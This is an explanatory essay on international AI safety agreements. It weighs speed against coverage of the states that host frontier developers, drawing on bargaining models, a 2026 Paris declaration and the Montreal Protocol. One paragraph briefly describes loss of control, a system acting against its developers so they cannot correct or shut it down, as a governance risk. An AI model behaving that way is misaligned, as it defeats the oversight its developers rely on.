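# Speed versus coverage in international AI safety agreements

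## What speed, coverage and depth mean in an AI safety agreement

International AI safety agreements are commitments by governments, sometimes together with companies, to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. They deal with matters such as testing new models before release, reporting serious incidents and keeping AI systems under human control. A government that wants common rules has to decide whom to negotiate with. It can invite nearly every state and spend time persuading the doubtful ones, or it can agree on terms with a few willing partners and leave out some of the states whose companies build the technology.

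On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris, in person and by video, and nine governments and nine AI companies signed a safety text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, did not sign, though *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. If the nine governments had waited for both countries, they might still have no agreement, or might have a weaker one. Because they went ahead, the text includes no commitments from the two governments with authority over most of the leading developers.

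### Measuring an agreement

Speed is the time an agreement takes, first from the start of negotiation to an agreed text, and then from that text until the members carry it out. One part can be short and the other long. United Nations delegates began talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess such weapons, in late March 2017 and adopted the text on 7 July, but the treaty did not take legal effect until 22 January 2021, three and a half years later. The starting point can be disputed. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests everywhere except underground, during ten days in Moscow in July 1963, but the negotiation took nearly five years if counted from the opening of the Geneva test-ban talks in October 1958. For a political declaration, the end point is harder to fix. The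 declaration takes effect on signature, so the time from text to practice looks like zero, but somebody still has to build the testing framework or the alert channel that the signatories promised.

Coverage means who an agreement includes. It is usually measured by the number of participating states, but for AI the share of leading developers that those states can legislate for and inspect matters at least as much. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses John Ruggie's definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states according to general principles of conduct. Following Vincent Pouliot, it adds that multilateral dialogue is inclusive and routine, which distinguishes it from minilateralism (a small group of powerful or willing states) and from coalitions of the willing (a group that goes ahead without the states that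 refuse). The Paris text easily meets Ruggie's definition, but it looks more like a coalition of the willing by Pouliot's criteria.

Depth is how much more an agreement makes its members do than they would have done without it. It is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have done had it not signed. If a government already tests eight in ten new models and promises to test them all, the depth of the promise is the remaining two in ten. An analyst can estimate depth in advance by comparing each promise with the members' existing law and practice, or afterward by recording what the members change. The two results may differ a lot if nobody enforces a demanding agreement.

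States already do different amounts to govern AI, so the same promise can be deep for one and empty for another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most had reasonably good institutions in place, but fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A promise to set up a responsible office would therefore add little in most of these countries, while a promise to run an incident-reporting channel would add something in more than two-thirds of them. The assessment relies on published arrangements, so it probably overrates governments that have announced more than they have done.

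### Where the leading developers are

Counting signatures gives Sierra Leone the same weight as the United States. That is reasonable for a treaty on diplomatic immunity, since every state sends and receives diplomats. It is less so for an agreement on frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time), because they come from very few places.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the institute's yearly AI Index, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea follows with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so it is not a complete count. Even so, the United States and China account for 80 of the 89 entries,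 and the nine Paris governments for three.

OpenAI released 19 of the year's 95 notable models and Anthropic released seven, and both companies signed in Paris. The corporate signatures therefore cover about 27% of the list, compared with about 3% for the governments' home jurisdictions. Google, with 12 models, and Alibaba, with 11, did not sign. A company's signature is a weak substitute for its government's. OpenAI can reinterpret or drop its promise, and the nine governments have no authority over what it does in its American laboratories, though they can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

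"Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier". Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index and found, with data up to December 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. On that measure, an agreement without the United States covers almost none of the frontier. The exception is Google DeepMind, which Epoch lists under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so the British government has some influence over a developer whose parent company stayed out of the Paris text. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) also shows the United States and China in the lead, but with a smaller gap. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, and Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%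 in March 2026.

Computing power is a useful check because chips are physical goods and leave customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. All other countries have less than a fifth. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that illicit imports through 2025 made up roughly a third of the country's total. Using Epoch's data, Dror Poleg finds that nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models is in the same two countries.

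Two consenting governments could therefore cover nearly all frontier development, and an agreement without them would cover little even if every other state joined. Other states still matter for particular parts of the supply chain. Stanford HAI points out that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan is therefore important to coverage even though it appears only once or twice in a list of models.

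### How states decide and what they take on

A decision rule sets whose agreement a text needs. Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participant objects. A delegation can let through a text it dislikes by staying silent, but any single delegation can also block the text. India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty this way in August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote the following month.

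Under a qualified majority, a set share of members, above half, can bind the rest. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers pass most EU laws, a measure needs the votes of 55% of the member states, or 15 of the present 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the Union's population. Leaving population aside, a measure passes once the fifteenth most willing government supports it, and the least willing government cannot block it alone. Few international bodies have a similar rule, since states seldom agree in advance to let other states' votes bind them.

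Negotiators can also keep a doubtful state in an agreement without letting it dictate the terms. An opt-out binds everyone except those who object in time. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, Norway objected and so remained legally free to hunt. A reservation is a state's statement, on joining a treaty, that a particular clause will not apply to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with its object and purpose. Opt-in commitments let each state add heavier duties to a light common text. Every UN member is a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, for example, but fewer than half have made the optional declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance. All three devices keep up membership by letting depth vary between members,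 so a membership list does not show how much each state has agreed to.

A treaty also needs a threshold for entry into force, the condition on which it becomes law for the states that have ratified it (given it their final approval). The nuclear Prohibition Treaty required fifty ratifications from any states. It has entered into force, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. The Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty instead required ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, India has never signed, and thirty years on the treaty is still not in force. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose between a plain count of ratifications, which could let the treaty become law without either of the states that matter most, and a requirement that both of those states ratify, which would let either one prevent it from ever taking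 effect.

The obligation depends on the type of instrument as well:

- A declaration commits a government politically, before other governments and its own public, but not in law.
- A code of conduct describes in detail how those who accept it should behave, in AI usually companies, and asks a state at most to encourage and monitor them.
- A treaty obliges each state that has ratified it, under international law, to do what it provides and to change domestic law where necessary.

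A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it is only obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Lawyers call undertakings without legal force soft law, and the state commitments on AI that Natorski describes are largely of this kind. A text's title is a poor guide to its legal force. The same Paris text is a "call" in the French president's office's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a "declaration" on the Dutch government's site. It uses the word "commit" throughout, but no court could hold a signatory to it on the basis of that signature.

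### Months for models, years for treaties

Time matters more here than in most diplomacy because the technology being regulated keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 13 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. In the four weeks between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the gains were small, such as the rise from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 150.2 for GPT-5.1 on Epoch's index. But GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 thirty-three months later. By comparison, the best Chinese model in the table scored about seven points below GPT-5.2.

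If states had adopted a treaty on frontier AI on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and it had taken as long to enter into force as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did, it would have taken effect at the end of September 2026. By then OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6, and any limit based on the best systems of early 2023 would have been far below the frontier. This calculation excludes the time needed to negotiate the treaty.

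Delay also reduces coverage. In October 2026, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) came from the Chinese company Z.ai and had the hacking skills that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a rule that takes two years to reach the developers of a dangerous capability will arrive well over a year after the capability has spread to anyone with enough hardware. An agreement between two or three governments might have covered everyone able to build the capability at first, but by then nearly all governments would have to join to cover everyone able to use it.

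But some treaties take effect quickly. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was in force by 10 October 1963, eleven weeks after its negotiators finished work in Moscow. Only three governments drafted it, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France and China did not join, and both later tested in the atmosphere. Drafters can also save time later by writing general duties into a treaty, such as testing before release, and putting the technical detail in an annex that members can revise without ratifying the whole treaty again.

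The case for going ahead with a few partners usually rests on the claim that a broad agreement must move at the pace of its most reluctant party, the one that will accept only the least demanding terms. This can be a claim about time, that the others must wait until this party is ready, or about depth, that they finish promptly with a text weak enough for it to accept. Under a consensus rule, with one text for all and no opt-outs, the claim is nearly true by definition, because the reluctant party can withhold its assent until the terms suit it. Where a majority can decide, or a state can stay in with an exemption, the claim needs evidence. Much then depends on who the reluctant party is. Negotiators lose little by outvoting or exempting a state with no frontier developers, but if they do the same to the United States or China, the agreement will not cover most of the industry it was meant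 to govern.

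## Does the most reluctant party set the pace? What bargaining theory says

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave this claim its classic form in a 1980 book on the fisheries of the north-east Atlantic. Under his "law of the least ambitious program," states will do no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts if they can manage a common problem only by agreement among all the significant parties and they judge each measure purely on its own merits. Klaus Naumann, a German general and former chairman of NATO's military committee, compared the same effect to a convoy that has to sail at the pace of its slowest ship.

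Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace the law to three assumptions. Every state that a decision binds must consent to it. States act on the consequences they expect. Each state cares only about its own gains, not what the others get. Under these assumptions, the state that wants least can refuse anything stronger than its preferred terms, and the others accept those terms because they prefer a weak agreement to none.

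Underdal allowed for exceptions, since other states can sometimes persuade, pay or pressure a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. A state may be pivotal for one purpose but not another. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. American consent mattered far more to the treaty's effect on the climate than to its legal existence.

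The condition that parties judge a measure on its own merits also sometimes fails. In the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious party in talks on a European directive on large combustion plants, which needed unanimous approval. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it then gave way.

Allowing majority votes does less than it seems to stop a reluctant party from setting the pace, because delegates who could outvote that party mostly choose not to. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental regimes in which the formal rule was unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but members decided that way in 79%. Qualified majority voting was the formal rule in 22% of cases but the practice in only 8%.

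The reluctant party's advantage also depends on what happens if the talks fail. It has the advantage if each state would then be free to do as it likes, but if an existing rule would stay in force, the states that like the rule have the advantage. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could veto their removal. Few binding international rules on AI exist yet, so Underdal's law applies almost fully to a first agreement. Once that agreement was in force, requiring unanimity to change it would keep it from being weakened, but would also let any reluctant party block an improvement.

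The order of votes can determine which program states adopt. Suppose two states must both consent, one proposes a strict program and the other a lax one, and both prefer either program to nothing. The state that prefers the second program voted on will reject the first, knowing that its partner will then accept the second. The states therefore adopt whichever program they vote on second. This holds only if nobody can reintroduce the rejected program.

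### Why states keep most of their promises

An agreement weak enough for every party to accept is also easy to obey. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars found that states usually comply with treaties even when there is little threat of punishment. They concluded that most lapses come from vague wording, weak administrations and events outside a government's control. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but not the conclusion that enforcement matters little.

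They compare judging treaties by compliance rates to the method of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. She hears equally few mistakes in both, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years on one that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties required little.

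Downs and colleagues support this with a model of two countries that charge tariffs of 100% and would both gain from cutting them. Each would gain even more by cheating while the other complies. Deeper cuts always need stronger enforcement in this model, because the reward for cheating grows faster with the size of the cut than the benefit of the treaty does. Each country has to threaten two periods of retaliation to hold the other to a 5% cut, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot hold them to a cut of more than about 37%.

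The historical evidence mostly points the same way. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and its successor let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Neither needed much enforcement. With oil tankers, governments improved compliance by changing the rule. For more than two decades they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. From 1978 they required separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can check in port. They also kept ships without the right certificate out of port or detained them at a cost to the owner of about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

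These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, and some cases do not fit. The treaties on American and Soviet intermediate-range and long-range missiles eliminated the former and cut the latter deeply, with little provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. That explanation is fair, but it implies that a change in what a government wants can replace enforcement. In AI, a government may be able to report full compliance with a safety declaration because it promised only what its laboratories were already doing.

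### Starting small

In 1996 the three authors said they did not know whether states had to choose between deep cooperation and a large membership. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) examined how founders should set admission standards and in what order they should admit candidates, and it argued for starting small.

In an example with eleven states, the states are numbered from 1, which wants the strictest common rule, to 11, which wants the loosest. If members decide by simple majority, the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven join, that member is state 6. If only the five strictest states found the organization, it is state 3, which wants a stricter rule. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept that rule. The argument is stronger if changing the rule requires unanimity, because the existing rule then stays in place when talks fail,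 and newcomers cannot loosen it without the founders' consent.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) uses this version of the model to show its weak points. A small group gets more from its members but nothing from the states it leaves out, so a deeper agreement doesn't necessarily do more good overall. States 1 and 2 could also relax to state 3's level and still comply fully.

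Later research on trade suggests that the order of admission does matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups making a first agreement have more varied preferences, which discourages deep commitments. They expect no trade-off between breadth and depth in follow-up agreements. AI negotiators are still mostly working on first agreements.

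### One standard or ten

Suppose ten states are deciding how strictly to regulate something. State 1 will accept a standard of at most 1, state 2 a standard of at most 2, and so on up to state 10. A state that accepts a standard of 4 supplies 4 units of effort, and a state outside the agreement supplies none.

If all ten states must adopt one standard unanimously, it can only be 1, and total effort is 10 × 1 = 10. If the *k* most willing states go ahead together, the least willing among them accepts 11 − *k*, so they supply *k*(11 − *k*) units. The total peaks at 30, three times the unanimous total, with five members at a standard of 6 or six members at a standard of 5. Smaller coalitions supply less, and state 10 alone supplies only 10 units, the same as the agreement among all ten.

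The coalition loses some of this gain if the restricted activity moves to places outside the agreement, which is called leakage. If a third of what the members stopped doing moved elsewhere, their 30 units would fall to 20. The unanimous agreement would do better only if more than two-thirds moved.

But if each state commits to the most it will accept, total effort is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, and no state has to be left out. Gilligan's main reply to Downs and colleagues is that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If each can have its own, letting in a reluctant state gives the others no reason to do less, because a state that wants to keep polluting is not asking its neighbors to pollute more.

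Unlike this arithmetic, his own model lets the members' commitments respond to one another. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone and a fifth would emit 2, making 6 in all. One of the four proposes a treaty. If all five join, the fifth state emits 1.34, the proposer about 0.51 and the other three 0.11 each, for a total of 2.18. If the four cleaner states exclude the fifth, it still emits 2, the other three emit 0.33 each, and the total is 3.47. The fifth state's cut is modest, but it benefits the other three enough that they make deeper cuts in return.

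Two features of the model limit the conclusions it supports. First, a refusal by any invited state cancels the whole deal and sends everyone back to the table, so states have no temptation to free-ride, that is, to benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, and by his own figures the fifth state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four. Second, the states know one another's preferences and settle in the first round, so the model leaves out the time that separate commitments take in practice. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a choice between two kinds of waste. A single agreement for everyone gives some states more inducement than they need, while a set of tailored agreements requires much more negotiating.

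Some problems also need a single policy. The countries that share the euro have one money supply, and governments argued for years over whether a "hard core" should go first. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members that kept different tariffs, including India, one of the most protectionist states in the world. Some AI rules have to be the same across countries. Governments that want to accept each other's test results need the same test, and an alert system needs a common definition of an incident. Other rules can vary by country, such as how many evaluators a government employs or how large a model must be before its developer has to report it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, also object to treating depth as one quantity, since agreements can be demanding in some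 respects and not in others.

### When the least careful state decides

Adding up countries' efforts makes sense for greenhouse gases, because a ton avoided in one country is worth as much as a ton avoided in another. It makes no sense for a weakest-link risk, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor able to cause the harm. If one laboratory lets a dangerous virus escape, the precautions at all the others cannot undo the escape. Protection against such a harm equals the lowest standard among the states able to cause it.

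The same ten states then give very different results, depending on how many of them are capable of causing it:

| Arrangement | Total effort | Protection if all ten states are capable | Protection if only states 6 to 10 are capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unanimous standard of 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| States 6 to 10 at a standard of 6, the rest at 0 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| States 6 to 10 at 6, the rest at 1 | 35 | 1 | 6 |
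| Each state at its own level | 55 | 1 | 6 |

When all ten states can build the dangerous technology, the coalition protects nobody, although it makes three times the effort of the unanimous agreement. Separate commitments add 45 units of effort to the unanimous total but no safety. When only the five most willing states can build the technology, the coalition gives six times the protection of the unanimous agreement, and the absence of the other states does not reduce it. If state 2 then becomes able to build it, the coalition's protection falls from 6 to 0 until state 2 joins, and cannot rise above 2 afterward.

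A government choosing partners for this kind of problem should therefore care less about how many states join than about whether the capable ones do. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, reached a similar conclusion about emissions, that states can overcome Underdal's law by negotiating in smaller groups of the most important countries. But a smaller group does not help if one of the capable states is the reluctant party, because Underdal's law then applies within the group.

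Free-riding is hard on weakest-link risks. If every other capable state holds to a standard of 5, a state that drops to 4 lowers its own protection to 4. The problem is states that find the standard too burdensome, doubt the danger, or expect another state to fail anyway. Willing states therefore benefit from spending their money and expertise on the least careful capable state, even if the same resources would produce far more effort elsewhere.

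### Who stays when leaving pays

Where states' efforts do add up, an agreement has to survive free-riding, and no world government can force a state to remain in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements would hold together. In the simplest version of the problem, each of *n* identical states gains the same amount from every unit of effort, whoever makes it (linear benefits), while the cost of a state's own effort rises with its square (quadratic costs). With suitable units, a state that makes an effort *q* when the total is *Q* gets a net benefit of *Q* − *q*²/2.

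1. A state acting alone compares the gain from one more unit, which is 1, with the cost of that unit, which is *q*. It stops at *q* = 1.
2. The *k* members of a coalition count the benefit to one another. One more unit from any member brings the group *k*, so each member goes on to *q* = *k*. Outsiders stay at 1.
3. Total effort is *k*² from the members and *n* − *k* from the outsiders. Each member ends up with *k*² + *n* − *k* − *k*²/2, which simplifies to *n* − *k* + *k*²/2.
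4. If one member leaves, the remaining *k* − 1 members reduce their effort to *k* − 1 each. The leaver makes an effort of 1 and ends up with (*k* − 1)² + (*n* − *k* + 1) − 1/2.
5. Members stay only if step 3 gives them at least as much as step 4. Subtracting *n* − *k* from both sides leaves *k*²/2 ≥ *k*² − 2*k* + 3/2, which rearranges to *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side factors into (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3), so the condition holds only for *k* from 1 to 3. No coalition of more than three states is stable, however many states there are.

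With ten states, each would put in an effort of 10 under full cooperation and get a payoff of 50, compared with 9.5 if they all acted alone. But a state that left the full agreement would get 81.5, so members keep leaving until three remain. Total effort is then 16 out of a possible 100. The three members get 11.5 each, and the seven outsiders, who do almost nothing, get 15.5 each. This matches Barrett's general finding that self-enforcing agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

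The figure of three countries depends on the model's assumptions. In Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), the largest group that can sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more, depending on the problem. Two changes to the simple model are especially relevant to AI.

One way to keep more states in the agreement is to penalize outsiders. If leaving costs a state a penalty *P*, the stability condition becomes *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 2*P*. Keeping all ten states in at full effort requires a *P* of 31.5, which is more than half of what each member gains from the agreement. A modest agreement needs a much smaller penalty. If all ten commit to a fixed effort of 2, each gets 18, and a state that leaves while the others keep their commitments gets 18.5, so any penalty above 0.5 keeps everyone in. Total effort is 20, compared with 16 under the three-member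 coalition. At a fixed effort of 4, the necessary penalty rises to 4.5. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement here, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues.

Nordhaus (2015) reached a similar result in *Climate Clubs*, using an economic model of climate policy. Without sanctions on non-participants, only coalitions that made minimal emissions cuts were stable, while small trade penalties on outsiders produced a large stable coalition. An AI club might similarly restrict outsiders' access to advanced chips. But the penalty has to hurt the outsider more than the members, which is doubtful if the outsider is the United States or China.

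The other change is to reduce the number of states that matter. With only two, each gets 1.5 alone and 2 in an agreement. If one openly withdraws, the other stops cooperating too and both get 1.5, so neither wants to leave. But a state that secretly drops its effort to 1 while its partner stays at 2 gets 2.5. A two-state agreement therefore deters open withdrawal but not hidden cheating, so it depends on verification, or checking that each party keeps its promises. Because frontier AI is developed mainly in two countries, Barrett's limit of three is much less discouraging for AI than for the climate.

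A treaty can also make staying out less attractive by setting a threshold for entry into force. If ten states agree that a treaty with an effort of 2 takes effect only when all ten have joined, a state that stays out gets a payoff of 9.5 instead of 18. The threat works only if the other nine would abandon the treaty, and once they have invested in it they will be tempted to go ahead anyway.

*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that when members cooperate only in part, a coalition that begins small can grow large. It also finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and soon expire. A short life is less of a drawback for AI agreements than for climate agreements, since negotiators would have to revise most technical limits on AI within a few years anyway.

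### Which AI dangers fit which model

Misuse of open-weight models is close to a weakest-link risk, because one permissive jurisdiction is enough to make a model available everywhere and nobody can recall the copies. Misuse of models that a company keeps on its own servers is closer to leakage. When careful providers refuse dangerous requests, some attackers will give up and others will move to a laxer service. A coalition of willing states can reduce that kind of misuse without ending it. Its members can also fix their own software and watch for attacks whatever other states do, so the damage depends less on the weakest link than the threat does.

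Loss of control means that a system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot correct it or shut it down. How much coverage matters depends on how bad the worst case is. If a single escaped system could do irreversible harm worldwide, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer able to build one, and a coalition without the United States or China would offer almost no protection. If failures are frequent but limited, harm grows with the number of careless deployments, and each additional careful state reduces it. Experts disagree about which of these is more likely, and governments that expect different worst cases will disagree about whether to wait for a reluctant party.

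Racing, in which developers or governments cut back on precautions for fear of falling behind, fits Underdal's assumptions badly because a state in a race cares what its rival gains. If each government would most like to be ahead while the other holds back, both will be tempted to cheat, and an agreement needs strong verification. If each would be content to slow down if the other did too, the only obstacle is mistrust, and fairly simple checks might be enough. These two situations are hard to tell apart from outside, since a government that fears cheating and one that plans to cheat may both refuse to sign. States without frontier developers have little to restrain in either case, though they could host data centers for companies that wanted to avoid the rules.

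In other parts of AI safety, each contribution adds to the total. A published method for detecting deception in a model, or a report on how an incident happened, is useful to everyone who reads it. Free-riding is likely but does little harm, because outsiders who contribute nothing do not undo the work. A few willing governments therefore have no good reason to wait for the rest.

In all of these models, a state chooses its own level of effort, whereas companies do most of the work on AI and governments can only influence them. This weakens a coalition whose members cannot control their own developers, but it also gives a coalition some power over outsiders' companies. A developer in a country that refuses to join may accept the coalition's rules to win customers in member countries. The outsider's effort is then above zero even though its government has promised nothing.

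The bargaining models also assume that every state knows what it stands to gain. Governments do not know how dangerous the next generation of AI will be, or how much income and security they would lose by slowing it down. A government may be reluctant only because it thinks the danger is small, and evidence can change that belief more readily than it can change the cost of cutting emissions in a climate agreement. Shared testing of AI models is therefore more valuable than its place in a table of effort would suggest. It is also risky to fix an agreement's terms around what the most doubtful government will accept this year.

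Finally, none of these calculations includes the time that negotiations take. They hold the ten states' preferences and the list of capable states fixed, but in AI that list grows. A coalition that covers every capable state today might protect its members well for a year or two and then fail because of a state that nobody thought to invite. Waiting for that state would have left the members unprotected in the meantime.

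## Three earlier negotiations: ozone, landmines and biological weapons

Governments have handled reluctant countries in different ways. In 1987 a few dozen countries agreed to cut the gases that damage the ozone layer and let the rest join later. In 1997 a larger group banned landmines without the biggest military powers. Negotiators on biological weapons spent the second half of the 1990s drafting an inspection system that needed everyone's consent, and one government refused it in 2001.

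### Starting with the main users of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs could destroy the upper-atmosphere ozone that shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. By the end of 1978 the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries had banned CFC spray cans. Germany asked for the same ban across the European Community, without success.

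International talks on protecting the ozone layer began in January 1982. They first led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which asked states to cooperate on research but did not oblige them to cut anything. Negotiations on a binding agreement started in December 1986 and ended nine months later, when states adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, more than five and a half years after the first talks. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, fifteen and a half months after its adoption.

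The European Community was the main reluctant party. American negotiators sought cuts of up to 95%, while the Community, with Britain the most opposed, would at first accept little more than a cap on production. Luck played some part in the outcome. Dugoua (2021) recounts in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* that Britain's turn in the Community's presidency ended, leaving Germany, Denmark and Belgium, which all favored controls, to lead the European side. President Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, then unexpectedly overruled his own administration and approved the deal. The parties agreed to freeze consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, cut it by 20% from July 1993 and cut it by half from July 1998. The cuts were well short of the American proposal but far more than the least enthusiastic government had wanted.

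The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's edition of the treaty, lists 46 signatories, not including China or India. Of these, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed on the first day. To take effect, the protocol needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances. Eleven ratifications were easy to get, but the consumption requirement meant that the protocol could not become law without most of the big users and that no small user could delay it. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the Community had ratified, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union.

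The drafters used trade limits to discourage countries from staying outside. Each party had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to stop importing products that contained them. From 1993, a party's exports to outsiders also counted against its own consumption limit. A state could escape the import bans without joining if it met the same limits and reported its data. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modeled ratification as a game in which each government decides, period by period, whether to join. According to Dugoua, Wagner concluded that the trade limits promoted full participation.

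Poorer countries got better terms. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay each cut by ten years, as long as it stayed under that figure. For China, which then had 1.1 billion people, the limit came to 330,000 tonnes a year, close to a third of world use. China and India still held out until the richer parties agreed to pay. In London in 1990, the parties created a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol now has 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), which is more than the United Nations has.

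The protocol also gave its members an unusual way to tighten it. Two-thirds of the parties, if they represented at least half of the members' total consumption, could speed up or deepen the cuts for everyone, including those that voted against. The London amendment, whose text UNEP (the UN Environment Programme) publishes, replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of the developing and the other parties. The developing countries gained a collective veto as their membership grew. The parties have so far tightened the limits by consensus, but a government that objects knows that the others could outvote it. The 50% cut had a similar safeguard, since it would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, with two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A deadlock would therefore leave the stricter rule in place.

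These adjustments also take effect quickly. Those agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all parties by 22 September 1993, ten months later. A United Nations handbook contrasts them with the London amendment, which added new chemicals and bound only the states that ratified it. That amendment took about two years to enter into force. An AI treaty with a revisable technical annex could be adjusted in the same way.

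### How cheap were the substitutes?

A common explanation for the protocol's success, that it cost little because chemical companies already had replacements for CFCs, fits spray cans but not refrigeration and air conditioning. If it were right, the protocol would be an easy treaty of the kind that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about, and would offer little evidence about harder cases. Pump sprays already existed as an alternative to spray cans. For refrigeration and air conditioning, manufacturers began looking for chemical substitutes in the late 1970s and gave up around 1981, when they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

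Dugoua tested the explanation by counting scientific articles and American patents that mention any of 14 CFC substitutes. The comparison group was hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with similar uses and no connection to ozone. Before 1987 the counts for the substitutes were low and flat. Afterward patents rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier record, gives smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. Patents climbed gradually, and their increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as the treaty made those inventions valuable.

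The comparison cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other events that affected only CFCs. In March 1988, for example, scientists established that CFCs had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for substitutes with no consumer uses, so pressure from shoppers is an unlikely cause. Companies may still have been responding to national rules they expected with or without a treaty. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence that substitutes were not ready in 1987 is fairly strong.

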